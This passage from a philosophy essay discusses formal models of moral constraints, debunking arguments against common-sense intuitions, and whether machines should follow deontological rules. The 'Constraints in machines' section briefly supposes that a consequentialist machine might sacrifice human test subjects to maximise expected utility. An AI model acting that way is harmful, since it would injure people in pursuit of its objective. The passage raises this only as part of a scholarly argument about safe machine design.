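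One of his examples is cost-effectiveness analysis, which economists use to compare health programmes, often by measuring disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). In its simplest form, the analysis considers only the total effect on health, not how it is distributed. Economists know how to give extra weight to the worst-off but rarely do. When Christopher Murray discussed the design of the DALY in 1996, he proposed adjusting it for an ethical value only if many people held that value after deliberation and had persuasive reasons. He cited plenty of evidence that most people care about distribution, but judged the evidence too mixed to justify an adjustment. The default version therefore continued to ignore distribution, and policymakers often rely on such figures without fully understanding what they leave out.

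Schroeder's second example is a deontic logic by Paul McNamara, who wanted to represent acts that go beyond the call of duty. McNamara ranks possible worlds by how morally acceptable they are. Roughly, an act goes beyond duty if it occurs in some acceptable worlds but not in the lowest-ranked ones. This improves on standard deontic logic, which cannot distinguish generous acts from barely adequate ones.

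However, the ranking obscures another group of acts, those that are wrong but have better outcomes than the permissible alternatives. Many deontologists would say this of a doctor secretly vaccinating children against their parents' wishes. McNamara's single ranking has to put the vaccination below every acceptable act, perhaps next to giving slightly too little to charity. These two wrongs seem very different, and might call for different responses from the people affected. We could distinguish them by using one ranking for goodness and another for constraints. McNamara briefly mentions this possibility, but Schroeder couldn't find any published work in which he pursues it.

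Decision theorists may also ask deontologists the wrong questions. For example, Colyvan, Cox and Steele ask how to rank an act that is equally likely to fulfil an obligation or be morally neutral. Schroeder points out that the question may not arise for a Kantian who judges acts by their maxims, because the maxim already settles whether the act fulfils the obligation. Even if so, rejecting the question doesn't help an engineer who can clear a road with either a 1% or a 2% risk of killing someone and has to decide what to do.

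These costs don't show that a logic of obligation is better than decision theory, because McNamara's system is itself a logic of obligation. Schroeder thinks the system's benefits may well outweigh its costs, and he doubts that any formal structure is neutral between moral theories.

### Should ethics defer to common sense?

The second step of the argument assumes that a formalism should accommodate common-sense morality. Some utilitarians think common sense deserves much less respect. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) rejects the idea that moral philosophers should treat common intuitions as data and look for the theory that fits them best. He argues that if these intuitions are left over from our evolutionary history, it isn't clear why they should have any authority.

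David Hume observed that people love their children more than their nephews, and their nephews more than their cousins, and that their sense of duty follows the same pattern. Singer explains this by natural selection. We share more genes with closer relatives, so genes that lead us to favour them are more likely to spread. Singer also cites research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who asked people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception and come to no harm. Most people quickly say this is wrong. When they run out of reasons, many say they can't explain it but just know it's wrong. Haidt concludes that moral reasoning usually comes after the judgment and rationalizes it.

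In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, Greene (2014) bases a similar argument on the dual-process theory of moral judgment, which holds that some judgments come from quick, automatic responses and others from slower, more controlled reasoning. Greene associates deontological judgments mainly with automatic responses, and argues that a better understanding of moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism.

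These arguments threaten some parts of common sense more than others. The evolutionary explanation of family feeling challenges special duties, but it doesn't explain why we think Mary may not murder a stranger to save two other strangers. The influence of physical contact on trolley judgments is more awkward for deontologists, but experiments can show only that contact affects the judgments. To conclude that the judgments are mistaken, we also have to assume that contact doesn't matter morally, which brain scans can't establish.

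Utilitarians face a similar problem, because they rely on the belief that pain is bad, and evolution presumably explains that belief too. They could reply that this belief survives careful reflection, whereas belief in constraints does not. But then their case against constraints depends on reflection rather than evolution, and deontologists can reflect on constraints too.

Deontologists often describe this reflection as a search for *reflective equilibrium*, a method associated with Rawls. We adjust our principles and our judgments about cases until they fit together. In the "wide" version, they must also fit our other beliefs, including those about psychology and evolution. Someone who learns that physical contact has influenced her judgment about the footbridge case can discount that judgment and still believe in a constraint against murder.

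In *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism* (2005), Singer argues that understanding the mental shortcuts behind moral judgments undermines the common objection that utilitarianism clashes with intuition, and gives us a reason not to test moral theories by reflective equilibrium. According to *Fresh Air?*, his target in *Ethics and Intuitions* is the practice of criticizing a theory for conflicting with common intuitions. That criticism is certainly too quick if nobody has examined where the intuitions come from. But wide reflective equilibrium requires that examination, so the debunking arguments seem to be a reason to apply the method more carefully, not to abandon it.

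### Constraints in machines

In an essay for the website Reducing Suffering, Oesterheld gives a different reason for ignoring common-sense morality. He thinks non-consequentialist rules are hard to formalize and dangerous to build into powerful machines.

Such rules are difficult to formalise because they depend on distinctions between direct and indirect consequences, between doing and allowing, and between intending and foreseeing. Nobody thinks lifting an arm and bending a finger is wrong in itself, but it is wrong if the hand is holding a gun aimed at someone, because of what will happen next. A rule against killing must therefore specify which consequences count as part of the act, and a machine may not think in causal chains as people do. Oesterheld adds that almost everyone accepts "do not kill" while it remains vague, but a precise version would be controversial.

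Programmers have formalized several of these distinctions, but the verdicts can depend on how the programmer describes a case, as in Lindner and colleagues' model of the footbridge dilemma. This dependence partly supports his worry.

Oesterheld argues that the potential victims of a machine care about what happens to them, not about its motives or rules. We don't ask whether a thunderstorm has good intentions as long as it doesn't harm us. He thinks even deontologists might agree, because their principles are about how people should act and may not cover what kind of machine to build.

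He recommends that machines satisfy preferences instead. If no one wants a machine to kill people for their organs, it won't, and if people want it to act like a deontologist, it might do that too. But this protection is weaker than a constraint, because the patients who need the organs also have strong preferences, and enough of them could outweigh the preferences of the person with healthy organs.

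In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that a machine that follows a standard deontological theory needn't be especially safe. Deontology looks safer, he explains, because many deontological theories contain strong principles against causing harm, and logicians have already developed formal systems for reasoning about duties. Standard consequentialism recommends dangerous acts whenever they maximize expected utility, so a consequentialist machine might sacrifice many human test subjects. D'Alessandro also argues that when the risk of catastrophe is large enough, safety should come before morality. If he is right, even a proof that common-sense morality is correct wouldn't settle which principles to give a machine.

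### From a true theory to a good formalism

Singer, Greene and Oesterheld all question whether we should accept constraints or act on them, but a formalism can express constraints even if they are false. Utilitarians need to state constraints to argue against them, and engineers need to state them to compare them with other rules. So if we want a formalism for stating and comparing moral views, the second step of the argument is correct. It then requires only that some serious moral theory contains constraints, whether or not common sense supports them.

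The conclusion still doesn't follow. Suppose deontology is true, and we have a neutral logic in which people can state deontology and utilitarianism equally well. The truth of deontology doesn't support this logic, because the logic would have suited utilitarianism just as well if that had been true. Similarly, the fact that it is raining doesn't show that English is better than French for describing the weather, since both languages have words for rain and sunshine.

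If a formalism cannot state Mary's constraint, that is a good reason to want a more expressive one. But this reason applies whichever moral view is true, because it concerns the range of views a formalism can express.

By that standard, the lack of a utility ordering isn't an advantage. Utilitarians need one to state the reasons for their verdicts, and many deontologists also need comparisons, for example to state how many lives it would take to override a constraint. Adding rankings to a formalism that has only prohibitions lets it express more. Lacking an ordering is an advantage only when the ordering would bring unwanted conditions, such as the continuity axiom, which absolutists reject.

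Both rankings and Dietrich and List's formalism can represent any set of verdicts if we describe the options or their properties artificially enough, so the range of verdicts a formalism can represent isn't all that matters. A good formalism should also let people state their views in terms they would recognize. Schroeder's examples suggest that it should make important distinctions easy to notice too, though whether it does is harder to prove and depends partly on who is using it.

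A designer could instead build constraints into the formalism so that users can't remove them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version of double effect does something like this by banning the use of harm as a means. If such a constraint is correct, building it in counts in favour of the system, but the system violates the neutrality thesis. Its designers would also have to show that the constraint is correct before they could recommend the system on this basis. They couldn't use the system's verdicts as evidence, because those verdicts already assume the constraint.
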